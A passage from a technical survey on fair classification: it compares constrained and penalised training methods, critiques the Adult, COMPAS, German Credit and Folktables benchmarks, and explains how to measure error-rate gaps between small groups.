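| Hinge function for gradients only | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used the hinge function, training overshot the target and raised the error by 1.3 points. When the second player used exact rates instead, both ratios were 95.0% on the training data and slightly lower on the test data, and the error was no higher than without constraints.

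The method has no guarantee for neural networks trained with SGD. A single model may also never settle, because the game may have no equilibrium without randomisation. In the ten-borrower example, when the net multiplier is below 0.2, the classifier that minimises the penalised loss has a gap of 0.50, so the multiplier rises. Above 0.2, the minimiser has no gap and the multiplier falls, so training switches back and forth between the two classifiers.

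A companion paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), shows that many goals fit this framework. A rate constraint can limit any weighted sum of the shares of positive and negative decisions on chosen datasets. Demographic parity does not use the labels, so a designer can impose it on a large unlabelled sample.

They also give practical advice on how to write the constraints:

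- Limit the difference between rates instead of their ratio. If each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate.
- Compare each group with the whole population instead of with another small group. The smaller the dataset behind a constraint, the greater the risk of overfitting or a degenerate solution.
- Consider a minimum accuracy for every group if some groups are much harder to classify. Exact equality may be possible only with a useless classifier.

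### A method that also handles sufficiency

The reductions approach handles only constraints that are linear in the classifier's decisions, so it cannot impose sufficiency, which conditions on those decisions. For example, the share of approved applicants who repay has the number of approvals as its denominator, and that number changes with the classifier.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, get around this by fixing an interval for the rate in advance. Suppose at least 80% of the approved applicants in group g must repay. Multiplying both sides by the approval rate gives

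P(y = 1, ŷ = 1 | s = g) ≥ 0.8 P(ŷ = 1 | s = g)

which is linear in the decisions. Their meta-algorithm solves one such problem for each of a series of intervals and keeps the most accurate result. If the lowest group's rate must be at least 0.8 times the highest and the search moves in steps of 0.01, there are 80 problems.

Each solution is a threshold rule on estimated probabilities, like Menon and Williamson's. The rule can work with or without the applicant's group as an input. It does not randomise, so it cannot split applicants exactly on the threshold, such as the middle-income borrowers above.

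The method depends heavily on the probability estimates. Celis and colleagues prove that its error can exceed that of a comparable fair classifier by up to twice the distance between the estimated and true distributions. The fairness guarantee also weakens as the estimation error grows. They used Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple model that treats features as independent within each class. The method gave these results on Adult, where each ratio compares the lower group's rate with the higher group's. The false discovery rate is the share of people classified as positive whose true label is negative.

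| Constraint | Accuracy | Ratio of positive-prediction rates | Ratio of false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Positive-prediction rate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| False discovery rate | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

There was little room to improve the false discovery ratio, because the unconstrained classifier already had a ratio of 0.84. Imposing both constraints reduced accuracy to 0.44, far below the 0.75 achieved by labelling everyone negative. On COMPAS, the false discovery ratio reached only about 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a post-processing method, and Celis and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to the poor fit of the Gaussian model. The meta-algorithm is mainly useful to a designer who needs sufficiency and has good probability estimates.

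### Penalties

A penalised method minimises

L̂(f) + λ × (a measure of the gap)

with a weight λ that the designer chooses. The model then learns by ordinary SGD, without a second player or a mixture.

Fairret, a software library by Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, provides differentiable penalties of this kind for differences in statistics between groups. The designer chooses which statistic to equalise, and the library computes it from the model's scores so that it has a useful gradient.

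Minibatches cause a difficulty for such penalties. Suppose both groups have a true TPR of 0.80, and a minibatch contains 20 positives from group a and 5 from group b. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.16/20 + 0.16/5) = 0.20

so the absolute gap in a minibatch averages about 0.16 although the true gap is zero. The average of the minibatch penalties is therefore not the penalty on the full data, and SGD minimises something other than the intended objective. Larger minibatches reduce the bias, but a rare group may need very large ones.

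FERMI, which Lowy and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a penalty that avoids this bias. It measures the statistical dependence between prediction and group:

Σ P(ŷ, s)² / (P(ŷ) P(s)) − 1

where the sum runs over all combinations of prediction and group. The penalty is zero if the two are independent. For equal opportunity, the probabilities refer to people with positive labels only. Lowy and colleagues rewrite the penalty as the maximum, over some auxiliary variables, of an average over individual examples. Minibatches then give unbiased gradients, and the algorithm converges for any batch size. The f-FERM method of Baharlouei and colleagues, from 2024, extends the idea to a family of measures of the distance between distributions, called f-divergences, and also has a convergence proof.

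The proofs assume smooth models, and convergence here means reaching a point where small changes no longer improve the penalised objective. The gap may still be large at that point. Both methods also calculate the penalty from predicted probabilities, so the gap in the actual decisions still needs checking.

FERMI's penalty also gives little weight to small groups. With two groups and two possible decisions, it equals

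w(a) w(b) DEO² / (r (1 − r))

where w(g) is group g's share of the creditworthy people and r is their overall TPR. For the first loan table, with 400 and 100 creditworthy people and a DEO of 0.20, the penalty is 0.035. If group b had only 10 creditworthy members and the same TPR, the penalty would be 0.006, so a designer would need about six times the weight to penalise the same gap equally.

### Deep networks

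Kliachkin and colleagues compared constrained and penalised training of neural networks that use US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their first experiment used data on 17,917 people from Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white groups, and a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average losses to 0.005, and the network did not receive race as a feature.

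They tested four algorithms for the constrained problem:

- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) raises or lowers a price according to the violation in each minibatch and adds a squared penalty for the violation.
- SSL-ALM adds a smoothing term that keeps successive models close together.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step, to find a direction that reduces the loss while respecting an approximation of the constraints.
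- The switching subgradient method takes a step to reduce the loss if the constraint currently holds, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the violation.

The table gives the means and standard deviations of the test results over ten runs. With two groups, the separation gap is half the average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap.

| Method | Error | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, unconstrained | 0.209 ± 0.019 | 0.155 ± 0.015 |
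| SGD with fairret penalty | 0.211 ± 0.019 | 0.141 ± 0.028 |
| ALM | 0.244 ± 0.007 | 0.114 ± 0.014 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 ± 0.013 | 0.108 ± 0.018 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 ± 0.020 | 0.123 ± 0.059 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.212 ± 0.020 | 0.168 ± 0.036 |

SSL-ALM gave the best compromise, reducing the separation gap by about 30% while raising the error by 1.4 percentage points. Kliachkin and colleagues also recommend plain ALM, but it raised the test error more. Its sufficiency gap on the test set was 0.221, compared with 0.061 for unconstrained SGD. The test set had only 1,792 people, so small differences between the methods mean little.

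The switching method satisfied the training constraint best, but its separation gap was no smaller than the unconstrained network's. The constraint equalised average losses, which does not guarantee equal error rates.

Kliachkin and colleagues state that no existing algorithm has guarantees for the general setting, where the objective and constraints are averages that can only be estimated from samples, and a standard network makes both non-convex and non-smooth. Only three of the algorithms they review allow randomly sampled inequality constraints, and all three rely on assumptions that such networks may not satisfy. For example, the proof for SSL-ALM covers only linear constraints.

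### Constraints or penalties

Cotter and colleagues argue that a constraint, unlike a penalty weight, has a fixed meaning. Requiring a TPR of at least 0.80 in one region means the same thing whether the model has one other constraint or a hundred, while the right penalty weight for one goal can change when the designer adds another. A constraint also makes it easier to verify that training achieved what the designer intended. Kliachkin and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Ramirez and colleagues that argues in detail for constraints over penalties in deep learning, and report that their own results agree with it.

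Their second experiment shows how hard it can be to choose a penalty weight. The network predicted incomes in Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status and a limit of 0.05 on the difference between each group's average loss and the mean across groups. They trained a penalised network with several penalty weights and measured the results on validation data.

| Penalty weight | Average loss | Largest violation of the limit |
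|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |

The required weight, about 0.4, can be found only by trial and error. In the Oklahoma experiment, raising the fairret weight from 2 to 4 increased the loss from 0.421 to 0.676, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. SSL-ALM was less sensitive to its settings. However, in Virginia, penalised SGD performed about as well as the constrained methods once Kliachkin and colleagues had tuned the penalty.

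A penalty can also miss good models. Suppose the bank in the ten-borrower example had a third useful classifier, with an error of 0.17 and a gap of 0.25. It would be the best single classifier at ε = 0.25, but no weight on the gap would select it. Its weighted sum of error and gap is lower than that of the classifier with no gap only if the weight is below 0.12, and lower than that of the classifier with a gap of 0.50 only if the weight is above 0.28. Grid search has the same weakness because it also minimises a weighted sum.

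Penalties are practical because they fit into existing training code and return one model. FERMI and f-FERM also have convergence proofs that the constrained algorithms lack for comparable problems. Penalties suit a designer who has no fixed tolerance and wants to see a range of trade-offs by training at several penalty weights.

Constraints are the better choice when a law or policy sets the tolerance, provided they limit the rate specified in that law or policy. A limit of 0.005 on a difference in average losses is as hard to interpret as a penalty weight. The argument that a constraint's limit has a fixed meaning therefore supports the proxy-Lagrangian much more than it supports the constraints in the neural-network benchmark.

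### Choosing a method

For a linear model or decision trees, the reductions approach is the natural method to try after FERM, using grid search if the bank cannot randomise its decisions. For a neural network, the proxy-Lagrangian controls the actual rates, but a penalty is simpler to set up. None of these methods uses the applicant's group at prediction time unless the designer includes it as a feature.

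| Method | Models | Measures | Group needed at prediction | Randomised | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERM, convex version | Linear and kernel | Equal opportunity, equalised odds | No | No | Covers average scores, not the DEO | One training run |
| Reductions, exponentiated gradient | Any that accept weights | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | No | Yes | Near-optimal if the learner solves each weighted problem | One training run per round |
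| Reductions, grid search | Any that accept weights | The same, with few groups | No | No | None for meeting a chosen tolerance | One training run per grid point |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | Any trained by gradients | Any rate constraint | No | Yes, at most m + 1 models | Convex problems only | One long run and a linear program |
| Meta-algorithm of Celis and colleagues | Threshold rules on estimated probabilities | The same as reductions, and sufficiency | Optional | No | Depends on the probability estimates | One convex problem per interval |
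| Fairret | Any trained by gradients | Differences in group statistics | No | No | None on the size of the gap | One training run per weight |
| FERMI and f-FERM | Smooth models trained by gradients | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | No | No | Converges, but without a limit on the gap | One training run per weight |
| SSL-ALM and similar algorithms | Neural networks | Differences in average loss | No | No | None in this setting | One training run, plus tuning |

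## Choosing benchmark datasets

Researchers comparing these methods need data on which the methods can give different results. The unconstrained model should have a clear gap between groups, and the test set needs enough positive cases in each group to measure that gap. The labels must also have the meaning assumed in the constraint. The most popular datasets vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

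Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021. Adult appears in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Researchers still rely on these three datasets. In a February 2026 review of methods that combine group and individual fairness, by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 13 of the 16 listed works use at least one of them. The review's text puts each dataset at about 20% of the studies, but that is roughly its share of all dataset mentions; the review's table lists Adult and German Credit in nine works each and COMPAS in eight. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses all three, along with Bank Marketing, which records a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns.

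The main newer alternative is Folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the package.

### Sizes and smallest groups

The DEO depends on the positive cases in each group, so the last column of the table gives their number in the smaller group.

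| Dataset | Source and year | Positive label | Rows | Positive share | Sensitive attribute and smaller group | Positives in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US Current Population Survey, 1994 | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 24% | Sex: women | 1,769 |
| Adult | As above | As above | 48,842 | 24% | Race: non-white | 1,080 |
| German Credit | Bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Loan repaid as agreed | 1,000 | 70% | Age: 25 or under | 110 |
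| German Credit | As above | As above | 1,000 | 70% | Foreign-worker status: foreign workers | Under 50 |
| COMPAS | Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | No rearrest within two years | 5,278 | 53% | Race: white | 1,281 |
| ACSIncome | ACS, 2018 | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 37% | Race: smallest group | About 1,120 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | ACS, 2018 | Has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 30% | Race: smallest group | About 2,240 |
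| ACSMobility | ACS, 2018 | Same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 74% | Race: smallest group | About 1,990 |
| ACSEmployment | ACS, 2018 | Employed | 3,236,107 | 43% | Race: smallest group | About 4,100 |
| ACSTravelTime | ACS, 2018 | Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 44% | Race: smallest group | – |

The counts for the three older datasets cover each full dataset, and most come from *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023). A test set usually contains only 20% to 30% of the rows, which leaves 22 to 33 younger borrowers with good credit in German Credit and about 350 to 530 high-earning women in Adult.

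The ACS row counts are national, but the counts of positives come from *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) and cover only training data from 12 western states. The paper gives identical figures for public coverage and travel time. These figures fit public coverage better, because they show a positive label for a third of the people outside the smallest group, and the national share is 30% for public coverage and 44% for travel time.

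Keeping every racial category can make groups far smaller. In the Adult training data used in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, the smallest of five racial groups has 246 people, 35 of whom earn more than $50,000. In COMPAS, the smallest of six racial groups has six people.

Donini and colleagues used Arrhythmia, a cardiology dataset, and Drug, a psychology dataset on drug consumption, in their experiments. Neither is among the nine datasets that Fabris and colleagues found in ten or more articles.

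### German Credit

German Credit is the only one of the three main datasets that records actual lending decisions. Everyone in it received a loan, so it has no information on people the bank refused. It also has a much larger share of bad credits than the bank's real loans did.

If the chance of inclusion depended only on whether the borrower repaid, this oversampling changes a classifier's accuracy but not its true and false positive rates, or the DEO computed from them. A classifier with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.50 has an accuracy of 0.745 on German Credit, but 0.83 on a population in which 5% of borrowers default. The accuracy lost to a constraint on this file is therefore a poor guide to what a bank would lose by applying it.

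The version of the German Credit data that most researchers use came with incorrect documentation. Grömping corrected it in a 2019 report, *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the corrected file as *South German Credit* (2019), reports "severe errors" in the old coding information. Users of the R programming language can also get a corrected version through rchallenge's *German Credit Data*.

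The most damaging error concerns sex. The file records sex and marital status in a single variable, and one of its codes covers women who are married, divorced or separated as well as single men. The old documentation wrongly assigned each code to men only or to women only. The sex of the many borrowers with the shared code cannot be recovered.

Many researchers have continued to use sex anyway. Fabris and colleagues list several papers that do, including the SearchFair paper by Lohaus and colleagues, whose German Credit results therefore do not compare men with women. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) also splits the variable into 690 men and 310 women.

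The error can make a real gap look smaller. If 40% of the people labeled as women are single men with the same TPR as other men, a true gap of 0.10 between men and women would appear as 0.06. If single men have a different TPR from other men, the measured gap could be too large. Researchers cannot correct the measured gap without knowing how many single men there are.

The old documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so it labeled the German majority as foreign. Fewer than 5% of the borrowers, or fewer than 50 people, were foreign workers. Swapping the names of two groups doesn't change the DEO, so numerical results remain valid, but interpretations of them don't. A constraint that seemed to help foreign workers may have helped the German majority. If the foreign workers repaid at the average rate of 70%, there are at most 34 good credits among them, and a 30% test set would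 contain about ten, which is too few for a useful estimate of the DEO.

### Adult

The Adult dataset comes from a better source, a survey that trained interviewers conducted for the US Census Bureau with a sample designed to represent the population. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker turned the data into a machine-learning benchmark in 1996, and in 2021 Ding and colleagues found more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

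Their main criticism concerns the $50,000 income threshold. In 1994, the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. Few people in either group therefore have a positive label, which makes both groups easy to classify. A logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for black people and 92.7% for women. Adult is unusual in this respect, because machine-learning models often do worse on disadvantaged groups. Labelling every woman negative would be correct for 89% of them, so the figure for women is less impressive than it looks.

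Ding and colleagues needed the original incomes to test how much the threshold matters, so they traced Adult to the March 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey and reconstructed a slightly larger version with 49,531 rows. They then varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each value, they trained boosted decision trees and applied three fairness methods: a pre-processing method, the reductions approach and post-processing.

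The results depended heavily on the threshold. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold of about $25,000 than at one of about $50,000. When the reductions approach enforced demographic parity, the remaining gap in true positive rates grew steadily with the threshold. At high thresholds, positive cases were so few that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became too wide to compare methods meaningfully.

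A finding that a constraint reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult may therefore result from the $50,000 threshold. The task also has no obvious practical use, since few institutions need to predict whether someone's income exceeds a fixed amount. Ding and colleagues also cite the dataset's age, thin documentation and outdated categories as reasons to replace it.

### COMPAS

ProPublica's journalists built the COMPAS dataset to audit the COMPAS risk score. They combined court, jail and prison records, partly by matching names and dates of birth, and some mismatches and clerical errors remain. The score's developer replied that the dataset lacks several risk factors that the score uses.

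The label is the main problem for a fairness constraint. Fabris and colleagues note that it records rearrest instead of reoffending, so the uneven policing that Oneto and Chiappa described can distort it. Criminal history, one of the features, has the same defect.

The direction of this error depends on which label counts as positive. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver treat no rearrest as positive because it is the favourable outcome. The positives then include people who reoffended without being caught, and equal opportunity cannot correct for such false positives in the labels (see the section on biased labels). Le Quy and colleagues treat rearrest as positive, so undetected offences leave some reoffenders labelled negative. Equal opportunity works despite this error only if the error is random within each group, which uneven policing makes unlikely.

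The choice of positive label also changes the constraint. Equal opportunity limits the difference between groups in the rate of correct predictions, among people who were not rearrested in one version and among people who were rearrested in the other. DEO values from two papers that use COMPAS can therefore measure different things. The smallest group with a positive label also shrinks, from 1,281 white defendants to 822.

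Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, observed that researchers had used the files without looking closely for processing errors. He found that recidivism rates in the official release depend spuriously on the date. Fabris and colleagues classify this as data leakage, because a model can learn from a pattern that would not exist in practice. The files also do not clearly show whether a defendant was in custody before trial.

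*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao et al., 2021) advises researchers not to demonstrate new fairness methods on COMPAS, because results obtained without knowledge of the justice system could mislead the public debate about risk scores. This advice is sound for general comparisons of algorithms. Someone who studies criminal risk scores may still need the data, but has to analyse the arrest process as well as the classifier.

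### The Folktables tasks

The ACS tasks are large enough to avoid the problem of small datasets. They cover all fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can also test whether a result holds in another place or year.

Ding and colleagues applied three methods for demographic parity to ACSIncome, separately in each state, and found that results from one state often did not hold in another. Post-processing reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. The pre-processing method reduced the demographic parity gap by 10 percentage points in some states and barely at all in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in one state could violate it in another. Results varied less over time. For models trained on 2014 data, the gap hardly changed over the following four years, although accuracy declined slightly.

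With national data, the researcher also has to decide whether to apply the method once for the whole country or separately in each state, and this choice can affect the benchmark result. Post-processing gave an accuracy of 79.2% when applied nationally and 80.2% when applied state by state, and the gap in approval rates was below one percentage point in both cases.

The gap in true positive rate (TPR) between white and black people persisted with more data. On the reconstructed 1994 data, boosted trees had a TPR of 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for black people, a difference of 11.5 points. On the 2018 data, which has about 32 times as many rows, the difference was 14.8 points. The larger dataset gives a much more precise estimate of the gap, but features such as occupation and education still do not fully determine income, so classifiers still make errors, which can be more frequent for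 one group.

The ACS tasks cover only the United States, and ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, although other thresholds are available. Some tasks are also hard to learn. On ACSMobility, a logistic regression was 73.7% accurate, compared with 73.6% for predicting that nobody had moved. A model that gives almost everyone the same label leaves hardly any gap between groups for a fairness method to reduce.

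### Which datasets have a stable gap

In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) checked whether unconstrained models have a gap on each of the common datasets. They trained each model ten times, with different data splits and random seeds. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates and its standard deviation across the ten runs. The last column is the average divided by the standard deviation.

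| Dataset and groups | Gap, in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex as researchers usually code it | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 1.6 |
| German Credit, age | 8.3 ± 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 6.2 ± 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Adult, sex | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Adult, race | 8.8 ± 2.9 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, race | 20.1 ± 4.0 | 5.1 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 4.3 |
| ACSIncome, race | 6.2 ± 0.5 | 12.9 |
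| ACSMobility, sex | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.9 |

The ratio of the absolute gap's mean to its standard deviation matters because, as with minibatches, the mean is above zero even if the groups do not differ. If the true gap is zero and the estimates are normally distributed around it, the ratio is about 1.3. German Credit and Bank Marketing have almost exactly this ratio when the groups are defined by age. Both may have a real gap, but ten runs do not distinguish it from noise, so a method that appears to remove the gap on one test set may have had no effect.

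Han and colleagues conclude that not all widely used datasets consistently show unfairness, and advise against using those where the gap between groups is too small or too variable. Which datasets this rules out depends on the fairness measure. On ACSEmployment, the difference between men and women was only 0.9 points for equal opportunity but a very stable 10.8 points for equalised odds. The task is therefore a poor test of FERM with the standard constraint on positive examples, but a good test of a method for equalised odds.

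The size of the gap also depends on the model. Lohaus and colleagues measured a DEO of 0.24 on Adult with an unconstrained RBF classifier, about three times the figure for either sex or race in the table. Researchers should therefore check the gap of their own unconstrained model before testing a constraint on it.

### How preprocessing changes the results

Two papers that name the same dataset may use different rows, groups and features. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reports that researchers often leave out minority groups and fail to document preprocessing choices that influence fairness evaluations.

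In Adult, for example, many researchers delete the 3,620 rows with missing values, while others keep them or do not explain what they did. According to counts from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver and from Le Quy and colleagues, deletion removes 10.7% of non-white people but 6.8% of white people. About 13% of the deleted people have a positive label, compared with about 25% of those who remain.

Three versions of COMPAS are in use. The original file has 7,214 rows, ProPublica's filters reduce it to 6,172, and keeping only black and white defendants reduces it to 5,278. The last step excludes 894 people, or 14% of the filtered data. Researchers have a practical reason to exclude them, since a group of six is too small for estimating an error rate, but the results then don't measure how a classifier treats the people left out.

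Group definitions also vary. In German Credit, Le Quy and colleagues separate borrowers aged 25 or under from everyone else, while *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* separates people aged 25 to 60 from those who are younger or older. Only the second definition puts young borrowers and pensioners in the same group. Such differences occur even with Folktables. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) report 2.3 million rows for ACSEmployment, compared with 3.2 million in Ding and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt used only the four largest racial groups, but this hardly changed the size of the other four tasks.

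Published accuracies on the same dataset differ by more than most fairness methods are reported to gain or lose. Han and colleagues collected results from five well-known papers and found that accuracy varied by 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit, which they attribute to inconsistent preprocessing and data splits. This evidence is only suggestive, because the papers also tested different methods. Some of the accuracies were lower than predicting the same label for everyone would give. The lowest on Adult was about 0.68, while labelling everyone negative gives 0.76, and the lowest on German Credit was about 0.69, while approving everyone gives 0.70.

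### The case for the old benchmarks

Researchers who keep using the old datasets mainly want to compare their results with earlier work. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls Adult, COMPAS and German Credit a de facto benchmark and includes them for that reason, despite their known problems. It also includes three of the newer census tasks. Fabris and colleagues see some further merit in the three older datasets, which come from real human processes, contain sensitive attributes and have different base rates across groups. Using them also reassures readers that a researcher did not invent data to suit an algorithm.

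Researchers have good reason to repeat an experiment on an old dataset if they want to compare results, but the comparison requires the same rows, groups, label coding and split. A figure copied from an earlier paper into a table next to a new result rarely meets this condition. The researcher has to rerun the earlier method on the new version of the data, and can then run it on a better dataset with little extra work. Using the same data also does not correct a faulty variable. The sex variable in German Credit is wrong, so papers that rely on it do not measure a gap between men and women, even if their results are comparable with one another.

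Among these datasets, ACSIncome with race as the sensitive attribute is the best starting point for comparing methods under equal opportunity, preferably in several states and at more than one income threshold. Adding Adult allows comparison with earlier results, provided the researcher publishes the preprocessing code. German Credit is useful for checking that a program runs on a small credit file, but it has too few younger borrowers and foreign workers to rank methods by DEO. For claims about a particular use, such as lending or sentencing, Fabris and colleagues recommend looking for data from that field, and their survey documents more than 200 datasets. Bao and colleagues suggest well-designed simulations, in which the researcher knows the true labels and can make the smaller group as large as the test requires.

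## Measuring the gap when groups are small

A DEO computed on a test set only estimates the classifier's gap in the population. Its reliability depends mainly on the number of test examples with a positive label in the smaller group. For foreign workers in German Credit, that number is only about ten.

### The standard error of a gap

If a classifier approves each creditworthy member of a group with probability p, the TPR measured on n of them varies between test sets with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is its standard error. The two groups consist of different people, so the variances of their TPRs add up, and the standard error of the difference is

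SE = √( TPR(a)(1 − TPR(a))/n⁺(a) + TPR(b)(1 − TPR(b))/n⁺(b) )

where n⁺(g) now counts the positive test examples in group g. With large cells, the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contains the true difference in about 95% of test sets. In the first loan table, the bank measured a TPR of 0.80 on 400 people and 0.60 on 100. The standard error is 0.053, so the 95% interval for the gap of 0.20 runs from about 0.10 to 0.30.

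The smaller cell usually dominates this sum. At a TPR of 0.80, ten positives contribute √(0.16/10) ≈ 0.126 on their own, which means a margin of ±0.25 even if the bank knew the other group's TPR exactly. Reducing that cell's margin to 0.05 requires

0.16 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 246

positives, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 6,150. If both groups have cells of the same size, each needs twice as many.

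Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated a population in which the smaller group made up 20%, a fifth of each group had a positive label, and the TPRs were 95% and 90%. They needed at least 96,000 labelled examples for a 95% chance of measuring the 0.05 gap in TPR to within 0.01. Only 4% of those examples, or 3,840, are positives from the smaller group. The formula gives a similar figure, about 98,000, if the smaller group has the lower TPR.

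The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. In one comparison, the two groups have 43 and 31 hospital encounters with a readmission, from 38 and 24 patients. At a TPR of 0.80, the margin for that gap would be ±0.18 even if all 74 encounters were independent, and repeat patients probably make it wider. A minimum of 30 positives therefore excludes only the least precise comparisons.

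### Why the DEO is too large on average

The signed difference TPR(a) − TPR(b) is right on average, because errors in one direction cancel errors in the other. The DEO is its absolute value, so errors in both directions count as a gap. If the true gap is zero and the signed difference is roughly normal, the average DEO is

SE × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × SE

With a standard error of 0.13, a perfectly fair classifier has an average measured DEO of about 0.10. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows:

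| True gap | Average measured DEO, with a standard error of 0.13 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 |

A constraint that halves the true gap from 0.10 to 0.05 would lower the average DEO on such a test set by only 0.02 because of the bias. A drop that small would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem extends to other summaries of differences between groups, such as the difference between the highest and lowest rate. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups. Every summary they tested was too large on average, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A model can therefore seem less fair across languages than across age bands just because the data contain more languages.

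The squared gap is easier to correct than the absolute gap. On average, the measured squared gap exceeds the true squared gap by SE², so subtracting SE² corrects it. For a measured gap of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.13, the corrected square is 0.0225 − 0.0169 = 0.0056, or a gap of about 0.075. If the result is negative, the usual estimate is zero. This is the two-group case of the correction that Lum and colleagues recommend for the variance between any number of groups.

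They tried a version of it on Adult, using boosted decision trees and dividing people into five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. With uncorrected 95% intervals, the TPR appeared to vary clearly by both race and age. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data were also consistent with no variation.

### Small samples of real data

Ji and colleagues examined how much estimates vary in practice, using four fairness datasets. From each test set, they drew 1,000 random sets of 50, 100 and 200 labelled examples and computed the gap in TPR on each. Many estimates were two or three times the gap on the full test set, or larger. A considerable share had the wrong sign, which made the wrong group appear disadvantaged.

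In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) found the same instability when they also retrained the model. They trained language models to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, using the Bios dataset of about 400,000 biographies. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained one model per sample, holding out 30% for testing.

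Most of the small samples showed a lower TPR for female surgeons than for male surgeons, but some showed the opposite. A sample of 10,000 biographies includes only 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set, so classifying one woman differently changes their TPR by almost 0.07. The models trained on these samples also labelled only 41 test biographies as surgeons. Because the training and test sets shrank together, it is unclear how much of the variation came from noisy measurement and how much from unstable training.

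Jourdan and colleagues recommend demographic parity for small samples because its gap varied much less. This advice is weak for rare outcomes. The models classified about 1.4% of people as surgeons, so the gap between two groups can hardly exceed a few percentage points and therefore varies little. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a measure to suit the sample size may be inappropriate, since each measure has its own meaning. For example, a bank concerned about creditworthy applicants gains little from a precise estimate of the demographic parity gap, which compares approval rates among all applicants.

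### Intervals for small cells

The normal approximation behind the ±1.96 rule is inaccurate when a cell is small or its TPR is close to 0 or 1. The table shows 95% intervals from four methods for a group with ten creditworthy members.

| Method | 8 of 10 approved | 10 of 10 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.55 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
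| Wilson score | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

The normal approximation gives an interval that includes an impossible TPR of 1.05 in one case, and an interval of zero width in the other, as if the rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every possible true rate p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the measured rate.

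Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They wrote about tests of language models, but their main simulation applies to any rate. They drew true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. Even with 100 observations, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size.

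#### The bootstrap

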